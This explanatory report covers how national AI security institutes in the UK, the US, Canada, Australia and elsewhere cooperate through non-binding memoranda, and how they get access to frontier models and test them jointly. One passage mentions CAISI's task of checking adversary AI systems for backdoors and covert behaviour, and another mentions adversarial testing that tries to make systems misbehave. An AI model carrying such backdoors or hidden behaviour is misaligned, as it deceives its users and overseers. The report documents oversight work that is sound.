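# Bilateral cooperation between national AI security and standards institutes

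## What are the national AI institutes, and what can each one do?

A national AI institute is a public body that tests advanced AI models or supports technical standards for them. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and others followed. Governments set up the institutes because private companies build almost all of the most capable models, and before 2023 few governments employed anyone who could check whether such a model would help an amateur make a weapon or break into a computer network.

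The institutes often work in pairs. Two governments sign a short statement of intent, and their institutes then test the same model, exchange methods or compare results. What a pair can achieve depends on what each institute can contribute, and the institutes differ despite their similar names. Some run laboratories, while others are small offices that fund outside researchers or bring ministries together.

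### Four basic terms

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Many evaluations are benchmarks, which have a fixed set of questions and a fixed way of scoring the answers. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a benchmark that Scale AI developed in partnership with the American institute. Its 600 questions cover chemistry knowledge that could be used for good or harm. Scale tested roughly 30 leading models, which were generally about 50% accurate, with the best reaching about 67%. The models usually answered even when they had recognised a question as potentially dangerous. Accuracy reflects a model's capability and willingness to answer reflects its safeguards, so a model can do well on one and poorly on the other. Scale keeps the questions private because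 a model that has already been exposed to them can score well without having the skill.

Metrology is the science of measurement. If two bathroom scales give weights a kilogram apart for the same person, a metrologist wants to know how large an error each scale usually makes, and whether anyone has checked both against the same reference weight. Without those answers, the difference means very little. The same is true when two institutes obtain different scores for one AI model.

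A technical standard is an agreed written specification or method, usually voluntary, that a recognised standards body publishes. For example, no general law requires paper mills to make A4 sheets (210 by 297 millimetres), but printers, folders and envelopes in most of the world are designed for that size, so a mill that chose another would struggle to sell its paper.

A memorandum of understanding (MoU) is a signed statement of what the parties intend to do together. It normally has no legal force, so one party can't sue another for failing to do what it said it would.

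### From Bletchley Park to the present names

In November 2023 the British government held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The UK and the US each used the summit to announce an AI Safety Institute. The UK institute grew out of a small expert team, the Frontier AI Taskforce, and its job was to evaluate the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day. The US put its institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency of the Department of Commerce.

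Both institutes have been renamed. In February 2025 the British body became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Peter Kyle, then Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, said in a written statement that the new name "better reflects the team's essential remit" (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Kyle explained that the institute dealt with serious risks that have security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber-attacks or enable fraud and child sexual abuse. It did not deal with freedom of speech or decide what counts as bias. Kyle added a criminal misuse team, to work jointly with the Home Office, and promised that the institute would test models wherever they came from and share its research with allies. He also retained an earlier concern that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from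 people who misuse them. The change was somewhat controversial. In *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, Say noted that it came amid signs that the government was paying less attention to safety.

The US followed within months, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* dates the change to 3 June 2025. Lutnick gave a different kind of reason from Kyle's. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that censorship and regulation had been "used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

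Lutnick also gave the centre a list of tasks, many of which would suit any testing institute. CAISI was to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, help industry with voluntary standards, sign voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyber-attacks and biological or chemical weapons. It was also to examine the AI systems of America's adversaries for backdoors (hidden ways in) and other covert behaviour. Finally, it was to represent US interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and help secure American dominance of international AI standards, a task with no counterpart in Kyle's statement.

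In the autumn of 2026 the American centre took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Trump signed an executive order on 29 September to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". NIST had reworded its topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), by the next day. The centre's new name appeared on 12 October in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), and FedScoop's report of 28 October also used "CAISSI". The centre almost certainly changed its name in the two weeks after the order.

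Little changed besides the name. The centre's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists the tasks Lutnick set in 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". Usage is still unsettled. In early December, some agencies were still writing "AI" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). NIST has adopted the new term and has invited comments on a draft about "SI-driven uplift" (uplift is the extra help a model gives users beyond what they already know). CAISI is the handier label for the centre in any period because the US-UK memorandum of September 2025 uses that name.

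### Who the institutes answer to now

UK AISI started in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, abolished in July 2026. MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) dates the announcement to 21 July. Under the government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, responsibility for UK AISI passes to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister, along with AI strategy and public-sector AI adoption. A new AI Taskforce is in an Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Science and innovation policy went to an enlarged business ministry, and telecoms and online safety went to the culture ministry.

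This is arguably a promotion for the institute, since its findings now have a more direct route to the Prime Minister. But it also separates the testers from the officials responsible for British science. The Institute for Government, a think tank, warned that moving responsibilities around would create uncertainty and a loss of focus, just when DSIT had recovered from its own creation in 2023. The Institute of Directors, a business association, raised a related concern in *After DSIT*, that the break-up could fragment responsibility for technology policy. In practice, foreign partners need to know whom to contact about a joint test or a standard.

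CAISI formally remains part of NIST, but the White House has taken a larger role in running it. Reuters, citing the news site The Information, reported that around April 2026 Lutnick invited White House officials Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to co-manage the centre. Three senior CAISI officials were to move to the White House and report to them. In November, an Associated Press story carried by PBS News, *AP sources* (2026), reported that the arrangement was informal and had raised concerns about the centre's independence.

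ABC News' version of the same story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), called the centre "tiny" and reported that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. But the centre has not stopped publishing entirely. NIST's list of its output includes guidance on handling incidents during the training and evaluation of models, which was issued under the new name and so no earlier than the autumn. The draft on uplift is also open for comment until 22 February 2027.

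### The bodies compared

The table lists the two alongside six other bodies that sign or carry out bilateral agreements. The entries for those six describe the arrangements their governments announced when setting them up, except where a later date is given.

| Body | Parent | Legal basis | Staff and budget | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Cabinet Office (DSIT until July 2026) | Ministerial decision | Over 100 technical staff; about £66 million a year (2025) | Tests models and researches safeguards |
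| CAISI (US) | NIST, Department of Commerce | Decision of the Commerce Secretary; bills pending | Up to $10 million for fiscal year 2024 | Tests models, drafts guidelines, supports voluntary standards |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Government decision, 2024 | C$50 million over five years | Funds research; tests with the National Research Council |
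| Australian AI Safety Institute | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Government decision, 2025 | A$29.9 million | Tests models and advises ministries and regulators |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the economy ministry | Government decision, 2024 | – | Publishes evaluation guides, coordinates ministries, joins tests |
| South Korean AI Safety Institute | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, under the science ministry | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | About 30 staff planned | Tests models, researches risks, supports standards |
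| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University | Government designation, 2024 | S$50 million for the whole centre (2022) | Researches testing methods and joins tests |
| AI Norway | Norwegian Digitalisation Agency | Government decision, 2025 | – | Guides and coordinates the use of AI |

The money does not compare neatly. Some figures cover one year and others five, and Singapore's pays for a university centre that does other work as well. Even so, UK AISI is plainly the giant of the group, with an annual budget larger than Canada's for five years. A partner with a few dozen people cannot match it test for test, and will tend to contribute something narrower, such as knowledge of a language or a single field of research. AI Norway stands furthest from the laboratory model, and an agreement with it is mostly about policy and exchange. (The Canadian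 institute also shortens its name to CAISI, which has caused some confusion.)

### The missing statute

South Korea is the exception in the legal column. Most of the other institutes rest on a decision by a minister or a government, and ministers can rename, move or close the institutes they set up. Britain and the United States have provided examples of renaming and moving within two years.

Two bills in the US Congress would give CAISI a firmer legal basis. Senator Todd Young, a Republican, introduced the first on 26 February 2026 with one Republican and two Democratic co-sponsors. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would require NIST's director to establish the centre within 90 days of the act becoming law. Its mission would be to help companies and federal agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI systems. The bill lists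 seventeen functions, including cataloguing the existing ways of measuring AI and checking whether they work. Under two of these functions, the centre would coordinate with allies on building testbeds (facilities for repeatable tests) and work with its counterparts abroad to make research and standards compatible across borders. Lutnick's list of 2025 does not mention joint testing with allies. The bill would therefore make international cooperation part of the centre's legal duties, as well as making the centre harder to close.

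Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the second bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), on 27 April. It covers much besides CAISI, from research computing to deepfakes. Its section on the centre lists advancing measurement science as the first purpose, and would allow the centre to run evaluations and do research towards voluntary technical standards. The description of the centre's work includes the word "safety", which Lutnick had removed from its name. The centre would be established only if Congress funded it. Both bills went to committee, and both would write into law the 2025 name, which the administration has since dropped.

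### A testing laboratory and a measurement agency

The British and American institutes differ more than they appear to in press releases, and for joint work this difference matters more than any of the renamings. UK AISI is a testing laboratory inside a policy department. Its staff examine models so that ministers and security officials know what those models can do, and a finding is useful to them if it comes in time and is roughly right. The National Physical Laboratory handles Britain's measurement science and the British Standards Institution handles its standards work, so UK AISI needs the help of such bodies before one of its methods can become a standard.

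CAISI is part of NIST, which has looked after American weights and measures, under one name or another, since 1901. NIST usually produces methods that others can repeat. It publishes a draft, collects comments for weeks or months and then revises. NIST AI 800-3, one of its recent documents, argues that evaluators should state the statistical model behind their results, a concern more typical of measurement science than of policy advice. Both CAISI and UK AISI test models, so they differ in emphasis. In 2026 CAISI assessed Chinese models including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and it has run joint tests with UK AISI. But the two institutes have different ideas of when a joint test is finished. Once UK AISI has a result it can brief to ministers, CAISI may still want a procedure it can publish.

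Both institutes have moved closer to their heads of government in 2026, which may narrow this gap. If White House officials set CAISI's priorities, it will probably do more quick assessments and less long-term work on methods. UK AISI would then find it a more familiar partner, though a less useful one for writing standards.

Neither institute is a regulator, so neither licenses models or can keep them off the market. Both need a developer's consent to test a model before its release (pre-deployment testing). In May 2026 NIST announced agreements for such testing between CAISI and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. An executive order the following month kept early government access to the most cyber-capable models voluntary and, as The Washington Times (2026) reported, ruled out any reading of it as a licensing or clearance requirement. Kyle also described British testing as work done with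 the companies. One advantage is that a developer may show more to a tester that cannot punish it. But a developer can also decline, so neither government can promise the other access to a private company's model.

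## What do the agreements commit governments to?

Between April 2024 and November 2026, governments announced at least nine agreements on cooperation between pairs of institutes. Their titles vary (memorandum, joint statement, administrative arrangement), and none appears legally binding. They also differ in how much the governments said they would do and in whether outsiders could check that they did it.

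### The first memorandum, between Britain and the United States

Gina Raimondo, then US Commerce Secretary, and Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, signed the first memorandum on 1 April 2024, five months after their countries had announced the institutes. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) summarises it in about a page. The institutes were to build an "interoperable" programme of work, so that each could use the other's methods and results. More specifically, they intended to:

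- develop a shared approach to evaluations, including the methods, infrastructure and processes behind them
- run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model
- do technical research together
- explore exchanges of staff
- share information across all their work, within the limits of national law and of contracts

The joint test is the only commitment in the memorandum that specifies a number. The institutes can also carry it out without a developer's agreement, because anyone can use a publicly accessible model. Sharing information is harder because much of what an institute knows about an unreleased model comes from the developer, under a contract that may restrict who else can see it. The memorandum leaves such contracts in force.

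The two governments also intended to work with others on international standards for testing and to seek similar partnerships elsewhere. The memorandum took effect immediately, according to the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*. A much broader US-UK memorandum of September 2025, the Technology Prosperity Deal, also includes a clause on the two institutes.

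Neither government appears to have published the full text of the 2024 memorandum. The British publication page for *Collaboration on the safety of AI* offers only a summary and lists no update after 2 April 2024. Two other accounts of the deal include commitments that are not in the summary. The AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* includes an agreement to "share model access". *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, adds a pledge to share evaluation datasets. Both commitments may be in the full text, or these accounts may overstate the deal.

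### Britain's agreements with Canada, Australia and Norway

Canada came next, seven weeks later. The UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024) has the same wording as Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK on advancing artificial intelligence*. The Canadian title is more accurate, because the text is an announcement by two ministers. It has no clause on legal status or on how to end the arrangement. Canada had not yet opened its institute at the time.

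Parts of the statement are specific, however. UK AISI would share its priority access to the AI Research Resource, Britain's public computing facility for AI, with the Canadian institute for their joint research. The governments would put measures in place for secondments (temporary postings to the other side's staff). They would regularly exchange information about standards and work towards a memorandum of understanding. They also planned research with the American institute on "systemic" safety, which concerns the parts of society that use AI rather than the models themselves.

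The UK and Canada renewed their partnership on 13 October 2026, in the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). The partnership now has three priorities: developing compatible security standards, improving information sharing (partly through the Five Eyes intelligence alliance), and technical cooperation. As part of the technical cooperation, the institutes are to hold regular exchanges on model capabilities, new risks and evaluation methods. The governments will also be "exploring staff exchanges and coordinated evaluation activities".

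The renewal drops or weakens several commitments in the 2024 statement. It cites the 2024 partnership and a 2025 partnership on growth and innovation as its foundations, but it doesn't mention shared computing or the planned memorandum on AI safety. In 2024 the governments said they would set up measures for staff exchanges, and more than two years later they said they would explore them. Some secondments may have happened in between, though ministers would normally mention a working scheme. Canada's version, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026), has the same wording on all these points.

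Britain and Australia signed a memorandum in Canberra on 25 May 2026, but have released only brief material about it. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) says the institutes aim to share information on capabilities, risks and good testing practice, do joint research, and support the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), a wider group that includes both institutes. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* adds that the memorandum will "open the door" to staff exchanges. Neither government announced a joint test. Australia was still setting up its institute at the time, so it may have had few resources for testing.

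The most recent text is the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which ministers signed on 12 November. It covers six subjects, and cooperation between the institutes is third, after computing infrastructure and defence. The ministers committed only to "explore collaboration" in "potential areas". For UK AISI and AI Norway, these areas are sharing good practice on security and testing, with help from the two countries' cybersecurity agencies, and exchanging knowledge about advanced models. Britain's business ministry will coordinate the UK's work, although UK AISI now belongs to the Cabinet Office.

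### Agreements elsewhere

Britain is a party to six of the nine texts, one of them with Singapore. *New Singapore-UK Agreement to Strengthen Global AI Safety and Governance* (2024), from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, describes a memorandum of cooperation that the two countries signed on 6 November 2024. The memorandum covers research, international norms, information sharing, intellectual property and the joint development of testing frameworks. Designing a framework together is a smaller commitment than testing a model together, since each country can then use the framework alone.

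Two weeks later, Singapore made a slightly more ambitious arrangement with the European Union. *Singapore and the European Union Agree to Strengthen Collaboration on AI Safety* (2024), from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, lists joint tests of general-purpose models as a separate area of cooperation, alongside shared benchmarks and standards work. Senior officials, rather than ministers, signed the arrangement. The EU's side includes its AI Office, which helps to enforce the EU's AI Act and so has powers that the British and American institutes lack. According to the Atlantic Council, a think tank, the EU and the US had already announced in April 2024 that the AI Office and the American institute would work together on evaluation tools.

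When South Korea's institute opened in November 2024, the government promised memoranda with Britain, the United States, Canada, Singapore and Japan, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*. The memorandum with Canada followed on 8 July 2026. The institutes themselves signed it, according to Canada NewsWire's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding to advance AI* (2026). They will exchange information on risks and methods, support compatible standards for evaluating frontier AI, consult each other regularly, and "explore opportunities" to develop testing tools.

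The memorandum between Australia and Canada is the most useful to read because its full text is public. Australian ministers Ayres and Charlton reported in *Australia and Canada partner on safe and trustworthy AI* that Charlton had signed it at the AI summit in India. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources published the text on 5 March as *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026).

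The memorandum covers familiar subjects: information, standards, measurement science, safeguards, exchanges of talent, and studies of synthetic content such as deepfakes. Most of the text deals with administration. Each government had to name the officials in charge and notify the other within 30 days of the memorandum taking effect, and the two had to write a workplan within 180 days. If the last signature came no later than the memorandum's publication, the workplan was due by 1 September 2026. The memorandum does not require the governments to publish the workplan.

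The memorandum does not authorise anyone to share classified information. Each side should treat what it receives as confidential and give reasonable notice before passing it on. Intellectual property needs a separate contract. Each government pays its own costs, and neither should expect the other to spend more because of the memorandum. The two governments will settle disagreements by talking, without going to any court. Either can leave by giving six months' written notice.

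The table compares the nine. A dash means that the material the governments have published does not cover the point.

| Agreement | Date | Form | Joint testing | Staff exchange | Information | Standards | Money | Legal force | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK-US | 1 April 2024 | Memorandum; summary public | At least one test | To explore | Share, subject to law and contracts | Work with other governments | – | – | – |
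| UK-Canada | 20 May 2024 | Joint ministerial statement | – | Will set up measures | Share expertise | Regular exchange | Shared computing | – | – |
| UK-Singapore | 6 November 2024 | Memorandum of cooperation; press release public | Joint frameworks | – | Share between institutes | Work on global norms | – | – | – |
| Singapore-EU | 20 November 2024 | Administrative arrangement; press release public | Joint tests of general-purpose models | – | Share expertise and good practice | Joint activities | – | – | – |
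| Australia-Canada | 5 March 2026 (published) | Memorandum; full text public | Possible joint work on tools | Possible | Possible; nothing classified | Possible | Each pays its own costs | Not binding | Six months' notice |
| UK-Australia | 25 May 2026 | Memorandum; summaries public | – | Possible | Share capabilities, risks and findings | Good practice in testing | – | – | – |
| Canada-South Korea | 8 July 2026 | Memorandum between institutes; press release public | – | – | Share risks, methods and tools | Support compatible standards | – | – | – |
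| UK-Canada renewal | 13 October 2026 | Joint statement | To explore | To explore | Regular exchanges | One of three priorities | – | – | – |
| UK-Norway | 12 November 2026 | Signed statement; full text public | – | – | To explore | To explore | Subject to available resources | No rights or obligations | – |

### What the wording means in treaty practice

Treaty lawyers choose much of this language to keep a text from becoming a treaty. British practice recognises nothing between a treaty and a non-binding text. "There is no hybrid", according to the official guidance that a member of the House of Lords read out in Parallel Parliament's *Working Practices (International Agreements Committee Report) Debate* (2022). The test is whether the governments meant to create legal obligations, and their wording is important evidence of that.

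Lawyers use different terms for treaties and non-binding texts. *'Good' or 'bad' practices on the types of provisions, terminology or blocks* (Hill, 2024), a set of slides by a treaty lawyer who advises the British Foreign Office, lists the terms side by side. A treaty has "parties" that "shall" do things and "enters into force", while a non-binding text has "participants" that "will" do things and "comes into effect". Hill advises writing each provision of a non-binding text as an expression of intent.

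Australia's rules are much the same. The Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Australia's practice for concluding less-than-treaty status instruments* requires government lawyers to check every such text before signature and make sure it contains no treaty language. The department also supplies a model memorandum. The clauses on amendment, disputes and termination in the Australia-Canada text follow it almost word for word, so the six months' notice probably came from a template and not from negotiation about AI.

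"Intend to" states a plan, and a government that later changes its plan may have to explain itself to its partner. British and Australian lawyers treat "will" as an ordinary non-binding word, although it sounds firmer, while American lawyers are more cautious about it. In *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents*, the State Department's Office of Treaty Affairs recommended "intend to" instead of "will", which can express a binding commitment under American practice. The office also warned that the title "memorandum of understanding" doesn't determine whether a document is binding, since the United States has signed some memoranda that it considers binding. This difference in usage probably explains why the British summary of the US memorandum repeatedly uses "intend", while the Canadian statement of the following month often uses "will", so the wording isn't evidence that Britain promised Canada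 more.

A commitment to "explore" an idea requires even less. Two officials can fulfil their ministers' commitment to explore secondments by meeting once, discussing them and deciding against them.

The Norwegian statement makes activities "subject to available resources", so either side can decline one because it lacks the money or the people. The statement sets aside no money, so any project will have to compete with the institutes' other work. Australia and Canada's clause on costs has a similar effect. Governments can still fund joint work separately. In July 2025 the Government of Canada (2025) announced that it would invest in British-led research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, although nothing in the 2024 statement required it to. According to BetaKit's *Canada's AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart for research*, the Canadian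 institute would pay C$1 million into UK AISI's Alignment Project through CIFAR, a research organisation.

### Which promises can anyone check?

The published material on all nine agreements contains about five promises specific enough for someone to check later whether the government kept them. Britain and the United States promised to carry out a joint test. Britain promised Canada a share of its computing access, and the two countries promised measures for secondments. Australia and Canada promised to name contacts and write a workplan. Only the contacts and the workplan have deadlines, and both are paperwork that the public may never see.

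Most of the other promises are for continuing activities. They include the British-American plans for shared methods, research, information and standards, and most of the commitments in the two Singaporean arrangements and in those between the UK and Australia and between Canada and South Korea. They also include the standards work and regular exchanges in the UK-Canada renewal. The 2024 UK-Canada statement adds work on international scientific reports and the effort "toward" a memorandum. Even the joint tests in the Singapore-EU arrangement belong in this group, because the announcement gives no number or date. A couple of video calls a year would arguably satisfy most of these promises, so they are hard to break, and it is also hard to show that anyone has kept them.

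The agreements mention the remaining activities only as possibilities. These include staff exchanges in Britain's agreements with the United States and Australia and in the Canadian renewal, coordinated evaluations in the same renewal, and testing tools that Canada and South Korea might build. Nearly everything in the Norwegian statement is also only a possibility, apart from the ministers' agreement to stay in regular contact. The same is true of all the technical work in the Australia-Canada memorandum, because the list of subjects begins with "may include". The two governments said they would write a plan but left open whether it would contain any testing.

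Promises of joint testing have become weaker since 2024. The first memorandum included a promise to run a specific joint test, but none of the 2026 announcements does. However, the full British-Australian and Canadian-Korean memoranda may be more specific than the announcements, and institutes that already test together may see no need to promise it.

### Are non-binding agreements empty?

One objection to non-binding agreements is that a government that can withdraw without legal consequences has not committed itself to much. The UK House of Lords International Agreements Committee made a similar criticism in 2022 of a very different memorandum, under which Britain planned to send asylum seekers to Rwanda. The committee objected that nobody could enforce the memorandum's safeguards and that the government had avoided proper scrutiny, because a treaty must lie before Parliament for 21 days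 while a memorandum can take effect as soon as ministers sign it.

The complaint about enforcement was mainly about people's rights, and joint testing of an AI model by two institutes doesn't affect anyone's liberty. The complaint about scrutiny is more relevant, because the British-American memorandum took effect immediately and the public has seen only a summary of it.

Defenders of informal agreements argue that they can be made quickly. The ITU report describes bilateral agreements as becoming the "responsive layer" of AI safety governance, the part that can react quickly. Britain reached terms with Canada before the Canadian institute had opened, and with Australia while the Australian institute was still being set up. A treaty would probably have taken longer. Once an agreement is in place, technical staff know whom to call, what they must keep confidential and who pays. This is more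 useful than a right to sue for a researcher who wants to send an unfinished test to a colleague abroad.

Informal agreements are not always quick, however. Canada and Korea signed their memorandum about nineteen months after the Korean government promised it, and Australia and Canada gave themselves six months to write a workplan.

The agreements have led to some action. The institutes kept the one countable promise of 2024 that November, when they and Singapore's institute announced the results of a joint test on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone could download. That month they also published a joint test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which went beyond their promise because they had examined the model before its release.

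It is less clear how much credit the memorandum deserves. Two weeks after the signing, Donelan said in UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024), a statement of 16 April, that the institutes were already working together to align their scientific approaches. This suggests that some of the cooperation began before the memorandum, which then recorded it. The teams might well have run a joint test without it. A joint test was also the easiest kind of promise to keep, because the teams needed no outside permission to test a public model.

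Staff exchanges are harder to carry out. Somebody has to pay for the posting, the home institute has to manage without the person, and the host may need to arrange a security clearance. Britain and Canada were still "exploring" such exchanges in October 2026. Limited evidence suggests that an informal agreement is enough when two technical teams can do the work themselves, but achieves much less when they depend on a budget, a personnel office or a company.

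A treaty would not obviously achieve more than a memorandum. It could oblige the two governments to share what they know, but it would need the same exceptions for national law and for contracts with developers. It also could not by itself make a private company open its model to a foreign institute. The models the negotiators had in mind would probably be obsolete by the time both countries had ratified the treaty. A memorandum can also matter without being enforceable in court. The State Department's lawyers accepted in *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents* that a non-binding text may carry "significant moral or political weight".

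Secrecy seems the more serious drawback, because political pressure only works if people know what the governments said they would do. American law now partly addresses this. A US State Department (2023) rule implementing a change in the law requires officials to report "qualifying" non-binding texts to Congress and publish them, as they already did with binding agreements. A text qualifies if it is likely to have a significant effect on American foreign policy, or if the leaders of the relevant congressional committees ask about it in writing. Whether a memorandum between two testing institutes qualifies therefore depends largely on how important officials think it is. The Australian Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade keeps no central collection of such texts and leaves each agency to look after its own. Yet Australia and Canada published their whole memorandum, including its confidentiality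 clause, and Britain and Norway published their statement on the day they signed it.

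## How do two institutes test the same AI model together?

The British and American institutes have published three evaluations as a pair. They tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in July 2026. In a joint test, the institutes first obtain the model, which is often the hardest step. They then choose the risks to examine, divide the work, run the tasks, compare results, hear from the developer and publish.

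### Access comes from companies

Each institute makes its own agreements with companies to get models to test. A memorandum between governments does not give either institute access to a model, and neither can share a model with the other unless its contract with the developer allows it.

The American institute signed its first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which cover testing before release and some joint research. It had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. Lutnick made CAISI the industry's main contact in the US government for testing, so in principle a company has to deal with only one American office.

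Microsoft announced an agreement with UK AISI at the same time. According to Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, both agreements cover tests of its most advanced models and their safeguards, but the research programmes differ. Microsoft will work with the US institute on better methods for adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail or misbehave. It will work with UK AISI to study dangerous capabilities, safeguards, and how chatbots deal with people in sensitive situations. Microsoft did not announce any joint test by the two institutes. A joint test would have to stay within what both agreements allow.

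The two institutes also have different sets of partners. UK AISI has described voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI, and it signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025. Its blog lists no partnership with xAI, so CAISI may be able to see an xAI model early when UK AISI cannot.

Testers' access to a model can also vary. A tester may only be able to send the model questions, may also see its reasoning, or may get a version with the safeguards switched off. In one published example, METR, a non-profit organisation that tests models, could use Claude Mythos 5.1 and read its reasoning for ten business days before Anthropic released it (METR, 2026). METR ran only a few tests of its own and relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff.

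None of this is necessary for an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) so that anyone can run it.

### The American framework for early access

Since August 2026 the US government has had another arrangement for seeing models early, alongside CAISI's agreements. It comes from the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June. According to *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, a summary by the law firm McDermott, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" and design a voluntary framework for companies.

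A participating developer gives the government up to 30 days with a covered model before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as firms that run critical infrastructure. These partners get the model before the public does. A May draft gave the government 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The final version also gave the Commerce Secretary, whose department includes CAISI, a role in the consultations.

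The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was finished. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The White House had still not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

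The secrecy makes the framework hard to assess. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order itself for having the director of the NSA both set the standards and decide which models meet them, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments and that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

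Those criteria matter to the UK too, because the public accounts do not explain what role a foreign institute would have. If the US treated UK AISI as a trusted partner, British testers could receive a covered model before its public release, but only after the American agencies had finished with it. The framework covers only cyber capabilities, so CAISI's own agreements are still the obvious way for British testers to get access to models for work on biological or chemical risks.

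### When Washington asked to go first

In September 2026 the White House put American testers first, and UK AISI temporarily lost access to some models. The first sign came early in the month, when Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic had left UK AISI out of its pre-release tests for the first time. METR, an American non-profit, had early access to Mythos 5.1 and tested it.

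On 24 September the news site Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI new models until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior American official said the government wanted to secure US systems before companies shared the models with partners, and described this as the policy for every new frontier model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the two companies had launched on 22 September.

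However, a Cabinet Office spokesperson said that month that UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's most powerful model, before its public release, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

The White House then reversed its decision. On 11 October, The Telegraph reported that American developers could again give UK AISI early access, and Reuters relayed the report in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the restriction at 17 days. That count starts from Politico's report, and the gap in access was longer for Mythos 5.1.

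The American argument has some merit. A model that is very good at finding software flaws is dangerous to anyone who has not yet fixed them, and a government will naturally want to protect its own networks first. But testing in turn is a poor substitute for testing together, because the two teams never work on the model at the same time. If the Americans use their full 30 days and the developer wants to release soon afterwards, the British also get only a few rushed days.

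### Choosing the risks and dividing the work

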